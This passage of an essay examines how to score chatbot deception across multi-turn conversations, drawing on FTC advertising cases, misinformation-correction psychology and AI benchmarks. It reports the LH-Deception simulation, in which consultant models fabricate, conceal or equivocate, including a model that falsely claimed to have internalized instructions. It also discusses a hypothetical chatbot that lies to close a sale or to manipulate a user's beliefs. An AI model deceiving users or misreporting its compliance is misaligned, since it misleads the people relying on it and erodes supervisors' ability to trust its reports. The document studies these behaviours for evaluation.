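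When the final answer is wrong, its score doesn't show why. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) describe an assistant that records a traveller's request for a flight no earlier than 6 p.m. as a request for one before 6 p.m. Every flight it then proposes will be wrong, but the traveller's refusal doesn't reveal which step caused the problem. Their method estimates how likely each earlier step is to be at fault. At the highest error rate they tested, it ranked a faulty step first in 74.4% of failed interactions, against 62.8% for the best alternative method. A scorer can therefore partly diagnose a failure, but only by going back through the turns.

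Scoring only the final answer is harder to defend when readers act before the correction or copy out an earlier reply. One can argue that the cancelled flood policy is a matter of liability, and that a speaker who has honestly withdrawn a claim has done what honesty requires. That may be fair to a chatbot that made an innocent mistake, but it is too lenient to one that made the claim to close a sale and withdrew it after the customer had paid. And if the homeowner has emailed reply 1 to her husband, he may never see the correction in reply 4.

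## The case for scoring the impression left with the reader

The homeowner asked about her policy to find out whether it covered floods. If she leaves wrongly believing that it does, the conversation has failed, no matter how many of the replies were true or what the chatbot told her last. On this view, deception is wrong because it leaves someone with a false belief, and false statements are only the most obvious way to do that.

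A chatbot can also create a false impression with true statements alone, as in the earlier example of the burst pipes and the riverside customers, or by burying a correction. Suppose the chatbot puts replies 4 and 5 in the last two lines of a long message about photographing damage and filing claims. The homeowner skims it, misses those lines and leaves with 0.95 confidence in the false claim. The retraction is complete and the last answer is true, so the final answer scores 1.0 and per-turn scoring doesn't penalize the message. Only impression scoring distinguishes this chatbot from one that put the correction at the top.

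The method can also favor the speaker. If the homeowner asks for a short story in which an insurer pays for a flooded kitchen, the story leaves her with no false belief about her own policy, so the chatbot loses no points. A chatbot that has made an honest mistake can regain most of its score with a correction she can't miss.

### What the laboratories ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats honesty as much more than avoiding false statements. The model "never tries to create false impressions of itself or the world", including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature (suggesting something false without stating it). Because this rule covers only attempts, a model that misleads someone by accident hasn't broken it, though its impression score would still fall.

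The honesty section has no separate rule for a model that discovers its own earlier mistake, but its strong duty not to deceive people and its weak duty to volunteer information both apply. Other considerations, such as the business reasons of the company that deploys the model, can outweigh the weak duty. Suppose the chatbot realises after reply 1 that it was wrong. If it goes on to explain the deductible, as in reply 2, it is using a true statement to support a belief it knows to be false, so the strong duty applies. If the homeowner instead changes the subject to her car insurance and the chatbot lets the mistake stand, it still seems better to apply the strong duty, because the chatbot itself created the false belief, though one could argue that it has only failed to volunteer information.

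OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, and in October 2026 its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about "what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". That summary concerns the model's statements more than the reader's beliefs. The Spec's 2025 text went further and prohibited misleading users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

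The Model Spec's closest guidance on a model's own mistakes is in a new section on human oversight, under which the model should make errors and risks visible, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The section is mainly about keeping AI systems under human control, but a chatbot that applied it to customers would point out the mistake in reply 1 as soon as it noticed. KIberblick also reports OpenAI's concession that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

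### A definition built on belief

Ward and colleagues gave a formal definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). In their account, a speaker S deceives a target T about a proposition φ when three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T to believe φ.
2. φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Ward and colleagues define belief through behavior, so the definition can apply to AI systems without settling what goes on inside them. Roughly, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true. By this test, the homeowner who cancels her separate flood policy believes reply 1. They also define intention through behavior. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if bringing it about is part of the reason the agent acted as it did.

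The three conditions don't require a false statement, so a speaker can meet them with a true sentence, a gesture or a well-timed silence. They also don't require the belief to last. If the chatbot made its claim in reply 1 to close a sale, it deceived the homeowner as soon as she believed the claim, and reply 5 only ended the deception.

An impression score doesn't capture everything in the definition. If reply 1 was an honest mistake, the third condition fails and there was no deception, but the homeowner's belief is just as false and her score just as low. If the chatbot lies and she doesn't believe it, Ren and colleagues would still count that as a lie. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, however, the chatbot hasn't deceived her, and it gets full marks on impression scoring. An impression score therefore measures the harm that makes deception wrong. To show that the speaker was dishonest,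 a scorer also needs evidence of what the system believed and why it spoke.

### Reading the whole history

The best-developed test of deception over long interactions is the simulation in *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). One language model plays a consultant who must complete 14 connected tasks for a startup, from estimating the size of the market to planning the launch. A second model plays the supervisor, who gives feedback and allows up to three attempts at each task. The simulation also introduces random disruptions, such as lost survey data or investors who threaten to withdraw $500,000. After all the tasks are over, a third model, the auditor, reviews the history and records whether the consultant was deceptive in each exchange, how serious the deception was on a scale from 0 to 4, and whether it involved falsification (making something up), concealment (leaving something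 out) or equivocation (being evasive).

Across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, the auditor flagged between 21% of exchanges (Claude Sonnet 4) and 79% (an early-2025 version of DeepSeek V3). These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Of more lasting interest is the pattern Xu and colleagues call "chains of deception", in which the consultant first drifts slightly from its instructions and, unless the supervisor corrects it, ends up fabricating information. In one case the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give the round number when it cited a document. The model kept failing to do so, then claimed that it had "internalized the requirements" while still citing incorrectly. The claim seems harmless by itself, and only someone who has seen the earlier warnings and the faulty citations can tell that it is false.

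To measure what the history adds, Xu and colleagues compared their usual auditor with one that saw only the single step after each disruption. The auditor with the history found 7.1% more deceptive cases. Up to 12.6% of the additional cases involved subtle omissions or misrepresentations that came several turns after the disruption. If the single-step auditor had found 1,000 cases, the other would have found 1,071, and at most about nine of the extra 71 would have been of this kind. Xu and colleagues call this a substantial portion, which seems generous. Most models also deceived mainly by falsification, which a good per-turn scorer can often catch. But concealment and equivocation, which a check of individual claims tends to miss, became more common when the disruption was missing information.

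This experiment also differs from impression scoring in that the auditor reads the whole conversation but judges what the consultant wrote, rather than the impression it left with a reader. The supervisor is closer to a reader. It kept a running score of its trust in the consultant, from −1 to 1, and the more deceptive models ended with lower trust, which suggests that the supervisor noticed much of the deception. A fully deceived reader would have kept trusting the consultant, so high trust doesn't show that a speaker was honest.

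### The net impression in advertising law

For decades, US regulators have judged advertisements by the impressions they create, and have had to turn the idea into workable rules. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a seller's conduct is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled. It judges the net impression of the whole advertisement rather than the truth of each sentence. Accurate text may not make up for a false headline, for example, because a reasonable consumer may glance only at the headline.

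The Ninth Circuit applied this test in *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC* (2006). A group of companies mailed about 4.4 million offers of internet access, most with a $3.50 check attached to what looked like an invoice. Small print on the back disclosed that anyone who cashed the check agreed to pay a monthly fee. At least 225,000 people and small businesses cashed one. The companies charged them $19.95 or $29.95 a month on their phone bills, but fewer than 1% of them ever logged on. The small print was true, but the court held that the mailing created the impression of a refund, and that no reasonable person could find otherwise. The trial court had set consumer redress at about $17.7 million.

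One of the companies had commissioned a study in its defence. Of 256 participants who read the back of the mailing, 87.9% understood that cashing the check meant buying the service. The Ninth Circuit gave this little weight because the study tested only whether people understood the small print once it was pointed out to them, not whether they would notice it themselves. The same flaw can spoil an experiment on chatbot corrections. If the experimenter makes every participant read reply 5 and then asks what the policy covers, most will answer correctly, but the experiment won't show how many homeowners would have read that far.

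### When the truth comes later

A seller can add a disclaimer to a misleading claim, much as a chatbot can add a correction. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Adept Management Inc* (2018), the District of Oregon quoted and applied a test for disclaimers from *Removatron*, a 1989 appeals court decision. A disclaimer must be "sufficiently prominent and unambiguous to change the apparent meaning of the claims" and leave an accurate impression. A weaker disclaimer is likely to leave the consumer with two contradictory meanings.

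In *Adept Management*, the defendants sold newspaper subscriptions through mailers that looked like renewal notices from the newspapers. Small print at the bottom read "Renewal Offer - Not a Bill". The court found that this disclaimer didn't cure the deception, because the word "renewal" still implied a link with the reader's existing subscription. A longer notice on the back referred to magazines, so a newspaper reader could reasonably have thought it didn't apply to her.

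In the flood conversation, replies 4 and 5 would each fail the *Removatron* test alone, because reply 4 leaves no accurate impression and reply 5 leaves two contradictory statements. Together they pass if the homeowner notices them. A general warning at the bottom of the screen that the chatbot can make mistakes would probably fail, because it doesn't change the apparent meaning of "the policy covers flood damage".

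Disclaimers usually appear in the same advertisement as the claim. When the truth arrives in a later contact between seller and buyer, courts have been stricter. In *Resort Car Rental* (1975), the Ninth Circuit held that a seller breaks the law if it "induces the first contact through deception", even if the buyer learns all the facts before signing anything. In its policy statement, the FTC put this slightly more cautiously, writing that the law "may be violated" in such a case. The rule makes sense because by the time the buyer learns the truth, the seller has already used deception to get her attention and perhaps to stop her from looking elsewhere.

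The first-contact rule fits impression scoring less well than the net impression test does. A scorer who looks only at the reader's final belief would clear the seller, because the buyer ends up with a true belief. Under the first-contact rule, the opening is at fault whatever happens later, which is closer to per-turn scoring. An impression scorer can respond by measuring belief at each point where the reader might act. In the flood conversation, that means measuring after reply 3 as well as after reply 5.

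US law therefore judges a single advertisement as a whole but judges each advertisement in a series separately, and a conversation could be treated either way. If the five replies are treated as one advertisement, the correction counts towards the net impression, but if each reply is treated as a separate advertisement, reply 1 is deceptive despite the later correction.

The Fifth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Financial Freedom Processing, Incorporated* (2013) depended on a similar choice. Three companies had advertised that they could eliminate 30 to 60% of a customer's credit card debt in as little as 18 to 36 months. Two of their websites claimed that most clients completed the programs in that time, but at most 24% completed them. The companies disclosed many of the risks later, in sales calls and enrolment agreements. The trial court considered everything a customer had learned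 before buying and ruled for the companies.

The Fifth Circuit called this analysis "dubious" and cited the first-contact rule against it, but upheld the judgment. The FTC hadn't clearly raised the point, even when the judges pressed the agency, and had argued instead that customers were still deceived when they bought. The appeals court accepted the trial court's finding that reasonable customers were no longer deceived by then. The decision is weak authority for either side, because it isn't binding precedent and one of the three judges doubted that the trial court had made a legal mistake at all. It still shows how much depends on when a court measures the buyer's belief, since the same companies looked deceptive at first contact and acceptable at the point of sale.

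Courts have also accepted that a false impression can outlast the claim that caused it. Fair (2019), in *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement*, a staff outline of the agency's cases, explains that the FTC may order corrective advertising when a ban on future false claims wouldn't dispel the misperceptions left by earlier ones. In *Warner-Lambert* (1977), an appeals court upheld an order requiring the maker of Listerine to state in its advertisements, for a set period, that the mouthwash would not help prevent colds or sore throats. In *Novartis* (2000), the same court upheld a similar order against the marketer of Doan's pills, which had claimed that the pills treated back pain better than other painkillers.

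Some orders also specify who must receive the correction. Fair lists a 1994 settlement that required the oil company Unocal to mail corrective notices to the credit card holders who had received its unsupported claims about high-octane fuel. A scorer should likewise check the beliefs of everyone who received the false claim, including the husband to whom the homeowner emailed reply 1.

### A chatbot's warnings in court

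In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court had to decide how a reader would understand a false statement by a chatbot. The journalist Frederick Riehl had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, but later produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation.

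The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It reasoned in part that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact. OpenAI's terms and the product itself warned of inaccurate output, and ChatGPT had told Riehl during the conversation that it couldn't read the document. The court also noted that Riehl hadn't believed the accusation and had established within about an hour and a half that it was untrue. It separately found that Walters had shown neither the necessary fault by OpenAI nor any damages.

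A per-turn scorer would give ChatGPT's summary zero, while an impression scorer would find very little wrong, since the one person who read it ended up with a true belief. But that is largely because Riehl knew the subject and could check the real complaint. The homeowner has neither advantage, and nothing in her conversation warned her that the chatbot hadn't read her policy. The decision supports specific warnings more than general ones. A reader who sees "I can't open that document" knows which statements to distrust, while "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to everything the chatbot writes.

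### Readers the speaker can't control

The obvious objection to impression scoring is that a chatbot can choose its words but not how a tired or suspicious reader will interpret them. On this view, it shouldn't lose marks when careless readers misunderstand an honest answer.

The FTC judges a claim by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. Its policy statement quotes a 1963 decision about people who think that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. A bakery in the United States can still use the name. A claim isn't deceptive merely because "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience misunderstands it. But if reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. If the seller is addressing a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the agency considers how an ordinary member of that group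 would respond.

On this view, a scorer judges the chatbot by how a range of readers respond and decides how many misunderstandings are too many. Suppose 100 homeowners read the same honest answer. Afterward, 95 of them have a belief of 0.1 in the false claim, while five misread the answer and have a belief of 0.9. The average is 0.14 and the median is 0.1, but the median would still be 0.1 if 30 people had misread the answer, which is a significant share. The scorer should therefore report the share of readers who end up misled as well as a typical value. In the *Cyberspace.com* case, only about 5% of the mailings led to a cashed check. This isn't the share of readers who were fooled, since many recipients presumably threw the letter away, but it shows that looking only at the median recipient would have missed the harm.

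The comparison with never-misled readers also removes some of the effect of carelessness. If a careless homeowner would have ended at 0.3 after a truthful conversation but ends at 0.5 after the one with the false claim, her residual belief is 0.2, the same as in the original example. The residual belief for an honest chatbot should be close to zero even when its readers are careless, because both groups contain careless readers.

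A chatbot also has more control than an advertiser over what its readers infer, because its readers can reply. If the homeowner says she can now cancel her separate flood policy, the chatbot learns what she believes and can correct her before she acts. It is reasonable to expect more of a speaker who has just heard the listener's mistake.

### True beliefs by bad means

A harder problem is that a persuasive chatbot could score well by managing what people believe. Suppose that after reply 5, when the homeowner gives the early false claim a probability of 0.3, the chatbot falsely adds that her insurer has never paid a flood claim. This lie lowers her probability to 0.05 and so raises the impression score from 0.7 to 0.95.

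Measuring more than one belief partly solves this problem. The new lie has left her with a false view of her insurer's history, and a scorer who asks about that will find it. But the scorer has to ask the right questions, and a chatbot can also sway her without leaving a false belief. It might frighten her, flatter her, or repeat the truth until she gives up. Anthropic's constitution treats such methods as a separate fault from deception. It limits the model to legitimate means of persuasion, such as evidence and sound arguments, and bars techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. An impression score records only what the reader ends up believing, so enforcing this rule also requires examining the replies.

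Scoring by the plain distance between belief and truth, as the flood example does, can reward exaggeration. Suppose the wording of a policy is unclear, and two in ten policies with that wording turn out to cover floods. An honest chatbot tells its readers that coverage is unlikely but possible, and they put the probability that they are covered at 0.2. An overconfident one tells them flatly that they have no coverage, and they put it at 0. The honest chatbot's average error is (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.32, while the overconfident one's is only 0.2.

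Squaring the distances fixes this. The honest chatbot's average error becomes (0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.64) = 0.16, while the overconfident one's stays at 0.2. With squared errors, a chatbot does best on average by leaving its readers exactly as confident as the evidence warrants. This only works over many conversations, because the overconfident chatbot still scores better in any single case where the policy turns out not to cover floods.

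## How far a corrected claim goes on shaping belief

If a correction removed all of the false claim's influence, the homeowner would end at 0.1, like the reader who heard only the truth. Final-answer scoring would then lose nothing by ignoring replies 1 and 3 for anyone who stayed to the end and hadn't yet acted. The argument for measuring impressions depends on the extra 0.2, which so far is invented. Psychologists have been measuring the real effect since the 1980s. They mostly find that corrections work but the false claim keeps some influence, and they disagree about how much, partly because they compare different groups of people.

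### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published a version in 1988, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert made it well known in a 1994 article. Johnson and Seifert had already set out the method in two conference papers. In one, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), they gave 61 students a booklet of 13 short reports from the investigation. In the fourth report, a fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. In the fifth, a police investigator has heard that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Later reports describe thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. In the eleventh, the same investigator reports that the closet was actually empty.

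A second group read the same story without the retraction. Their eleventh report said that two firefighters had left hospital. A third group learned in the fifth report that the closet was empty, and read about the paint and gas only as goods sold in a store across the street.

Everyone then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten of its questions were about facts in the reports. Ten others, such as "What could have caused the explosions?", required an inference. A coder who didn't know which group each student was in counted the answers consistent with paint and gas having been stored carelessly.

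| What the group read | Average number of such answers |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, never retracted | 3.88 |
| Paint and gas in the closet, later retracted | 3.40 |
| Paint and gas only in the store across the street | 1.13 |

The claim added 2.75 answers relative to the third group when it was left uncorrected and 2.27 when the investigator withdrew it, so about 83% of its effect remained. That percentage is very uncertain because the groups were small and the difference between the uncorrected and corrected groups (3.88 and 3.40) was not statistically significant. In later experiments of this kind, a simple retraction typically cuts references to the false claim by about half. Forgetting can't be the main reason the retraction had so little effect here, since 80% of the students who read the retraction recalled it.

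A direct question alone would have missed most of this. Only 13.1% of the students blamed the paint and gas when asked what was responsible for the fire, but 64.5% referred to those materials at least once as if they had been there. Both percentages pool all three groups, so neither measures the effect of the retraction, but the gap shows how differently the same people can answer depending on the question. The homeowner might likewise say correctly that her policy excludes floods, then decide how much to keep in savings as though the insurer would pay for flood damage.

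Inference questions that ask what "could have caused" an event invite speculation, so a student who writes "gas cylinders" may only be guessing. The count shows that a claim still influences someone's reasoning, but not how strongly they believe it. The 83% therefore can't be converted into a probability like the homeowner's 0.3.

### Why people use a claim they know was withdrawn

One explanation is that people build a mental model of what happened, and a retraction with no alternative explanation leaves that model incomplete. Without the paint and gas, nothing in the story explains the explosions. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a 2025 review, describes people as relying on an incorrect but complete model rather than an incomplete one.

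Johnson and Seifert tested this in a second experiment, with 81 students. One group read only the correction, that the closet had been empty, and averaged 4.14 answers pointing to paint and gas. Another group also read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson, and averaged 2.60. Students who read about the rags but never about paint in the closet averaged 2.10, only 0.5 fewer than the misled students who were given the alternative explanation. The explanation worked less well on direct references to the paint and gas, which still averaged 3.25 among the misled students who received it, against 0.29 among those who had never read about the paint and gas.

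In the flood conversation, reply 4 leaves a gap of this sort and reply 5 fills it. That is a reason to expect a full correction to reduce the false claim's influence on belief more than a retraction alone would.

Another explanation concerns how people retrieve a withdrawn claim from memory. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, varied the timing of the retraction. Some students read it immediately after the claim, before the reports of smoke and explosions, and others read it near the end. The early retraction should have helped if the problem were a failure to revise old conclusions, because those students had drawn few conclusions yet. But the early group gave 4.0 answers pointing to carelessly stored materials, against 3.5 for the late group and 1.3 for students who had read from the start that the closet was empty. They seem to have retrieved the withdrawn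 claim when later facts needed explaining, without applying the retraction they also remembered.

*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that a detailed warning about this influence reduced people's reliance on outdated information but didn't end it.

Some readers may also remember the retraction but doubt it. In the warehouse story, the claim and its retraction come from the same investigator, and oily smoke and explosions fit paint and gas better than they fit paper and envelopes. A reader who suspects that the investigator was right the first time isn't obviously mistaken. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, a 2025 study, reports that the size of the effect depends on how willing people are to accept retractions.

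### How much remains on average

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give very different answers. They usually express a difference between two groups as *d*, the gap between the group averages measured in standard deviations. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues that covered 6,878 people, reported three such gaps:

- People who received misinformation believed it more than people who didn't, by 2.41 to 3.08.
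- People who also received a correction believed it less than people who received only the misinformation, by 1.14 to 1.33.
- Corrected people still believed it more than people who were never misinformed, by 0.75 to 1.06.

Dividing the last gap by the first suggests that about a third of the original effect remained, while subtracting the correction's effect from the misinformation's suggests that more than half did. The estimates probably differ because many experiments measure only some of these gaps, so each average comes from a different mix of studies. The remaining effect was larger when people had thought of their own reasons to support the misinformation. The homeowner might do this between replies 1 and 4 by working out why an insurer would want to cover floods.

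Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, found a far smaller remaining effect. Across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, the correlation was −0.05, where zero would mean that corrections had removed the effect entirely. This is equivalent to a *d* of only about 0.1 in magnitude, and it barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Estimates of the average remaining effect thus range from almost nothing to a full standard deviation, too widely for a scorer to take a standard figure from this literature and deduct it from every corrected conversation.

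Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well when the misinformation had a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. The flood chatbot has the advantage of correcting its own claim, but it also repeated the claim in reply 3 and didn't withdraw it until reply 4, which are disadvantages. Per-turn scoring penalizes the repetition, but final-answer scoring ignores both the repetition and the delay.

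The finding about delay fits poorly with the 1992 experiment, where the early retraction did no better than the late one. But that experiment had only about 20 students in each group and a gap of a few pages, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also provides little evidence about delays of days.

### The dispute over the average effect

Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis of misinformation about science covered 75 studies after they fixed some coding mistakes. The average effect of debunking was *d* = 0.11, down from 0.19 in the first version, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26, so it was not distinguishable from zero. They concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation "were, on average, not successful".

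*Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) objects that this figure pools the correction effect, which is how far a correction lowers belief, with persistence, which is how much belief remains afterwards. The meta-analysis entered persistence as a negative number. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) compares this to judging the diet of someone who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five-pound shortfall, counted as a negative, would suggest that the diet did nothing. When Simmons separated the two sets of results, the correction effect was 0.48 and persistence was −0.39, both clearly different from zero.

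Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to*, defended the combined figure. They had defined it so that zero meant as much persistence as correction. They had planned the study to find out which conditions make corrections more or less successful, and they wanted as many results as possible, but only 28% of the experiments measured both effects. They also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions. Researchers who study corrections seem to leave failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence seem to leave out cases where little persisted. Combining the two sets made the pattern more symmetrical.

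The two sides also disagreed about how other researchers had read the result. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers that used it as evidence that correcting science misinformation has little or no effect, while Chan and Albarracin counted six.

Butler and colleagues are right that a combined effect near zero is what one would expect if corrections typically moved beliefs about halfway back, and that it gives no reason to think corrections fail. The reply reports a separate correction effect of 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50, and states that its authors never suggested corrections had no effect. Their point about publication bias still matters, because the correction effect and the persistence effect may each be exaggerated when taken alone. By October 2025, researchers from both sides had signed *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*,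 a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, which concludes that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them.

The definition of persistence is also a problem for anyone scoring conversations. Chan and Albarracin measure it against people's beliefs before the misinformation, or against a control group. If the control group hears nothing, both comparisons amount to the starting-belief baseline, and by that baseline the homeowner shows no persistence. The control group in the 1992 warehouse experiment read the truth, that the closet was empty, which made the comparison stricter.

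### When doubting a retraction is rational

In a 2018 doctoral thesis, *(Dis) continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Connor Desai described false claims as having a lasting effect even after an unambiguous correction. Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020) argued that some of this effect is rational, because a retraction is also testimony and may be wrong.

In the flood conversation, for example, the homeowner puts the probability that she is covered at 0.95 after reply 3. Reply 4 then withdraws the claim. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the chatbot had no basis for the claim, which would return her to 0.5, and a 20% chance that it was right before and is now overcautious, which would leave her at 0.95. Her belief should then be (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.95) = 0.59. This is 0.09 above her starting point of 0.5, even though she has made no error in reasoning.

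This makes many older experiments hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much their participants should have trusted the retraction. A participant who still suspects the gas cylinders might be reasoning badly, or might be taking into account that the police investigator has already been wrong once.

### The ball-drawing experiment

Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025), in *Retractions*, avoided this problem by using evidence whose exact value they knew. Each round of their experiment went as follows:

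1. A computer chose a "truth ball", yellow or blue with equal probability, and put it in a box with four "noise balls", two yellow and two blue.
2. The participant saw two draws from the box, with the ball going back each time. The screen showed the color of each ball but not whether it was the truth ball or noise.
3. In each of the next two steps, the participant saw either another draw or a check on an earlier draw, which the computer picked at random. If the check revealed a noise ball, that draw was retracted. If it revealed the truth ball, the round ended, because the answer was known.
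4. After every step, the participant reported the probability that the truth ball was yellow, and more accurate reports raised the chance of a higher payment.

The main version had 366 participants, who each played 32 rounds. Suppose someone sees a yellow ball first. If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls are yellow, and if it is blue, only two are, so the probability that the truth ball is yellow should rise from 50% to 60%. A blue draw brings it back to 50%. If a check then shows that the blue ball was noise, the participant should return to 60%.

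Gonçalves and colleagues compared reports after such a retraction with reports in two other cases. In the first, people had seen only the yellow ball, which tests whether a retraction returns people to the belief they would have held without the retracted evidence. In the second, people had seen yellow, blue and then yellow again. The second yellow draw cancels the blue one just as the retraction does, so this comparison tests whether a retraction changes beliefs as much as equivalent new evidence. The correct report in all three cases is 60%.

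Retractions moved beliefs too little in both comparisons. On average, they left people 3.2 percentage points from where they would have been without the retracted draw. A new draw moved beliefs by 7.4 points on average, and an equivalent retraction moved them about half as much, 3.7 points less. On the log-odds scale, where each draw should have the same effect regardless of what came before, the shortfall was about 55%.

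The check needs to be random because a checker who looks only for errors reveals extra information. Suppose both draws are yellow and a random check shows that the second was noise. The participant should return to 60%. But if the checker had been certain to pick a noise ball, the right answer would be 67%. If both draws were noise, the checker would have picked the second only half the time, so picking it makes it more likely that the first was the truth ball. A perfectly rational participant would then appear to be still relying on retracted evidence. Corrections in ordinary life usually do target errors, which is another reason some apparent continued influence may be sensible.

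Neither reason applies in the ball experiment, because the checks were always accurate and the computer chose them at random. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. About 60% of participants answered every comprehension question correctly on the first try and 90% by the second, and the shortfall was, if anything, slightly larger among those who seemed to understand the task best. The shortfall also remained when participants reported their beliefs only at the end of a round, so they weren't just defending an answer they had already given. The experiment shows that people underuse retractions even when they have no reason to doubt them, though it doesn't show how much of the effect in ordinary life is rational.

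Gonçalves and colleagues' explanation is that retractions are harder to think about. A new yellow ball is evidence about the truth ball by itself, but learning that an earlier ball was noise is informative only when combined with that ball's color. The participant has to work out what to believe without that ball. Consistent with this, people took roughly 6 to 10% longer over retractions, and their answers were less accurate and more variable.

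The explanation also implies that retracting the latest draw should work better, because people can go back to the belief they held one step earlier. The shortfall in that case was 35 to 40%, compared with 50 to 55% overall. A chatbot's retraction may likewise work better if it comes in the next reply rather than later, as long as the reader hasn't drawn further conclusions in the meantime.

People also responded less to new draws that came after a retraction. Reply 5 may therefore change the homeowner's belief less than it would have without reply 4. That doesn't make reply 4 a mistake, because without it the chatbot would have contradicted itself.

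Applying the 50% figure directly to chatbots would be a stretch. It is an average, and the shortfall was smaller when the retraction contradicted what the participant currently believed, as reply 4 does for the homeowner. The experiment also removed any reason to prefer believing one color over the other, whereas a homeowner beside a river has a strong reason to want to be covered.

The chatbot should lose marks even for the part of the homeowner's remaining false belief that comes from reasonably doubting the retraction, because she would have had no retraction to doubt if it had told her the truth at the start. Why the belief persists matters more for repairing the damage than for scoring. If she doubts the retraction, the chatbot can quote the exclusion from her policy. If she believes it but doesn't work out what follows, it would help more to spell that out, for example that she shouldn't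 cancel her separate flood cover.

### Backfire and decay

Researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the "backfire effect", in which correcting a false claim makes people believe it more strongly. If corrections did have this effect, a chatbot that noticed its mistake might do better to keep quiet. Nyhan and Reifler reported the effect in 2010, in an experiment on claims that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. One of the largest attempts to reproduce it, by Wood and Porter in 2019, tested corrections of 52 statements on 10,100 people and found no backfire for any of them, as The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) recounts. The same article points out that Nyhan and Reifler have also helped write several of the papers that failed to find the effect.

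Although repetition makes claims seem truer, studies have also failed to replicate the form of backfire in which a correction strengthens belief in a false claim by repeating it and making it more familiar, according to *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, a 2025 eye-tracking study. A chatbot can therefore name the claim it is withdrawing, which makes the retraction much clearer than a vague apology.

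The more serious problem is that the effect of a correction can fade. Nyhan's *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* reviews evidence that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, but that these gains often fade or are overridden by new claims from politicians and the media. A scorer who asks the homeowner what she believes right after reply 5 is therefore likely to measure the correction's effect when it is strongest.

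Measuring again a month later would help, but only if the scorer also retests the readers who were never misled, because they forget things too. Suppose the misled homeowner's belief in the false claim has drifted back up from 0.3 to 0.45, while the second homeowner's has risen from 0.1 to 0.2. The residual belief, which is the gap between them, has grown only from 0.2 to 0.25. The other 0.1 of the first homeowner's 0.15 rise is ordinary forgetting, which would have happened after an honest conversation as well.

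The decay may also be slower for a claim about an insurance policy than for a political claim, since politicians are unlikely to keep telling the homeowner that she is covered. But many of her neighbors probably share the misconception and may repeat it to her.

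## Whether the first or the last statement weighs more

The homeowner heard the false claim first and the truth last. If people give extra weight to what they hear first, which psychologists call a primacy effect, even a clear correction starts at a disadvantage. In a recency effect, the latest statement counts for more. Both effects occur, and which one appears in an experiment depends partly on when the experimenter asks people what they believe.

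### Lists of traits

In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people lists of adjectives describing a stranger. Some heard the flattering adjectives first, and others heard the same list in reverse. ideas42's *Primacy Bias* gives a modern version, which describes Steve as smart, diligent, critical, impulsive and jealous, or lists the same traits in the opposite order. People tend to like him better when his good qualities come first. *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, a 2025 paper, cites Asch's result as a well-known case of primacy.

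Later experimenters typically read out six or eight adjectives and then asked for a single rating. *Number averaging behavior* notes that primacy also appeared with lists of food words, so it isn't limited to judgments of character.

Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) suggest that people form a tentative view early and then distort later information to fit it. A homeowner who had accepted reply 1 might then take the remark about the deductible as a further sign that she was covered. But no trait in the lists retracts an earlier one the way reply 4 retracts reply 1. Calling Steve jealous, for example, doesn't withdraw the claim that he is smart.

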